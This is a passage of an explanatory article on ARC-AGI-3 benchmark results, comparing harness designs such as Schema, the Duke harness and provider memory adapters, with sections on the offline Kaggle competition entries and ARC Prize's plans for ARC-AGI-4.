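A harness can also have the model write its theory of the game as a program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe one called Schema. The model writes code that predicts what each action will do, checks the predictions against the results of its moves so far, corrects the code, and runs it to plan its next moves. This is induction again, but the model has to collect its own demonstrations. With the weights unchanged, Schema scored 99% on the public games using two Claude models and 95% using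 GPT-5.6 Sol.

### One harness for all, or each maker's own

The organisers want their leaderboard to measure how a model handles tasks it wasn't prepared for, and they worry that a harness can supply that preparation. Before launch they hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the other games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness evidently contained human knowledge of the first kind of game. ARC Prize also published a program that gets 100% on all the public games by replaying people's moves.

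That is a good reason to distrust high scores on public games, including Schema's, but a weaker argument against retained reasoning and compaction, which contain nothing about ARC. Another reason to distrust Schema's scores is that Zeng and colleagues used a second model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

OpenAI defends its settings on the grounds that it trains its models to work with them and uses them in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. A harness without them therefore tests the model in conditions that its users rarely meet. A common harness can also favour whichever company's models suit it. The comparison with humans supports OpenAI's case. ARC Prize says that people and models received identical information, but people remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, while Sol had only its notes.

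Model makers' own harnesses have drawbacks too. The preserved reasoning state is opaque, so outsiders can't inspect what a model has learned about a game. Companies could in principle add help for such games behind the interface. And a ranking of models on different harnesses compares whole products, so it's hard to tell how much of a lead comes from the model.

The adapter scores are better evidence of whether current AI can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people do, since memory is a general ability that people also use. The standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, but it partly measures how well a model chooses what to write down. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. In March it expected the best harness ideas to move into the companies' own systems, as chain-of-thought prompting did when it grew from an outside technique into o1.

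### The offline competition

The 2026 Kaggle competition on these games ran offline, like the ARC-AGI-2 contest, and entries had nine hours on one graphics processor. The organisers awarded a prize for the best open-source entries at the end of June.

Tufa Labs won that prize with The Duck, which uses Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights. According to ARC Prize, the model plays by writing and running Python, with the game state available as variables. When the conversation gets too long, the program deletes the oldest messages, as the standard harness did with Sol. This may do less harm in The Duck, because anything the model stores in the Python session could remain after the messages are deleted. Tufa Labs found that the model played worse with hand-made tools than when it improvised.

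The second- and third-placed entries both used Gemma 4, Google's open-weight model, with 31 billion weights. In both, the model took pictures of the grid as input and chose the next one to four actions. The second-placed program also had the model update a written reflection on the game about every ten steps. It detected when clicks on one type of object never had any effect and stopped making them. The third-placed program could generate several candidate actions and choose among them, but its best run had this feature turned off.

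Faisal reports that Tufa Labs also won the final competition, with 72.56%, and that Fields Model, the winner on ARC-AGI-2, came second. The $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. Frieder reached 75.56% on the running leaderboard with agents that tested guesses in short batches of moves. The agents saved reusable scripts, confirmed rules and rejected ideas in files that survived when the context filled up. He did not train weights on the test games, but after six hours his program switched to weights he had improved beforehand by reinforcement learning.

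The offline winner, whose model had to fit on a single processor, scored slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra did on the standard harness. The two scores are only roughly comparable because they come from different hidden games, and because contest entrants build their software for these games, while the standard harness is meant to exclude such software.

Alexis Fox and co-authors took first place in the paper competition with a method that keeps a complete record of what the model has seen and done and lets the model search it with code. Fox also led the work on the Duke harness, which ARC Prize had used in March to illustrate the dangers of specially engineered software. The method's idea is general, however, and fits the provider adapter results, which showed the value of a full history.

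### Plans for ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first three months of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. The organisers think AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them, and they cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. They believe such proofs draw on abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, including planning, memory and exploration. Scoring invention will be a new difficulty, because the designers of every ARC test so far knew its answer or winning state in advance.
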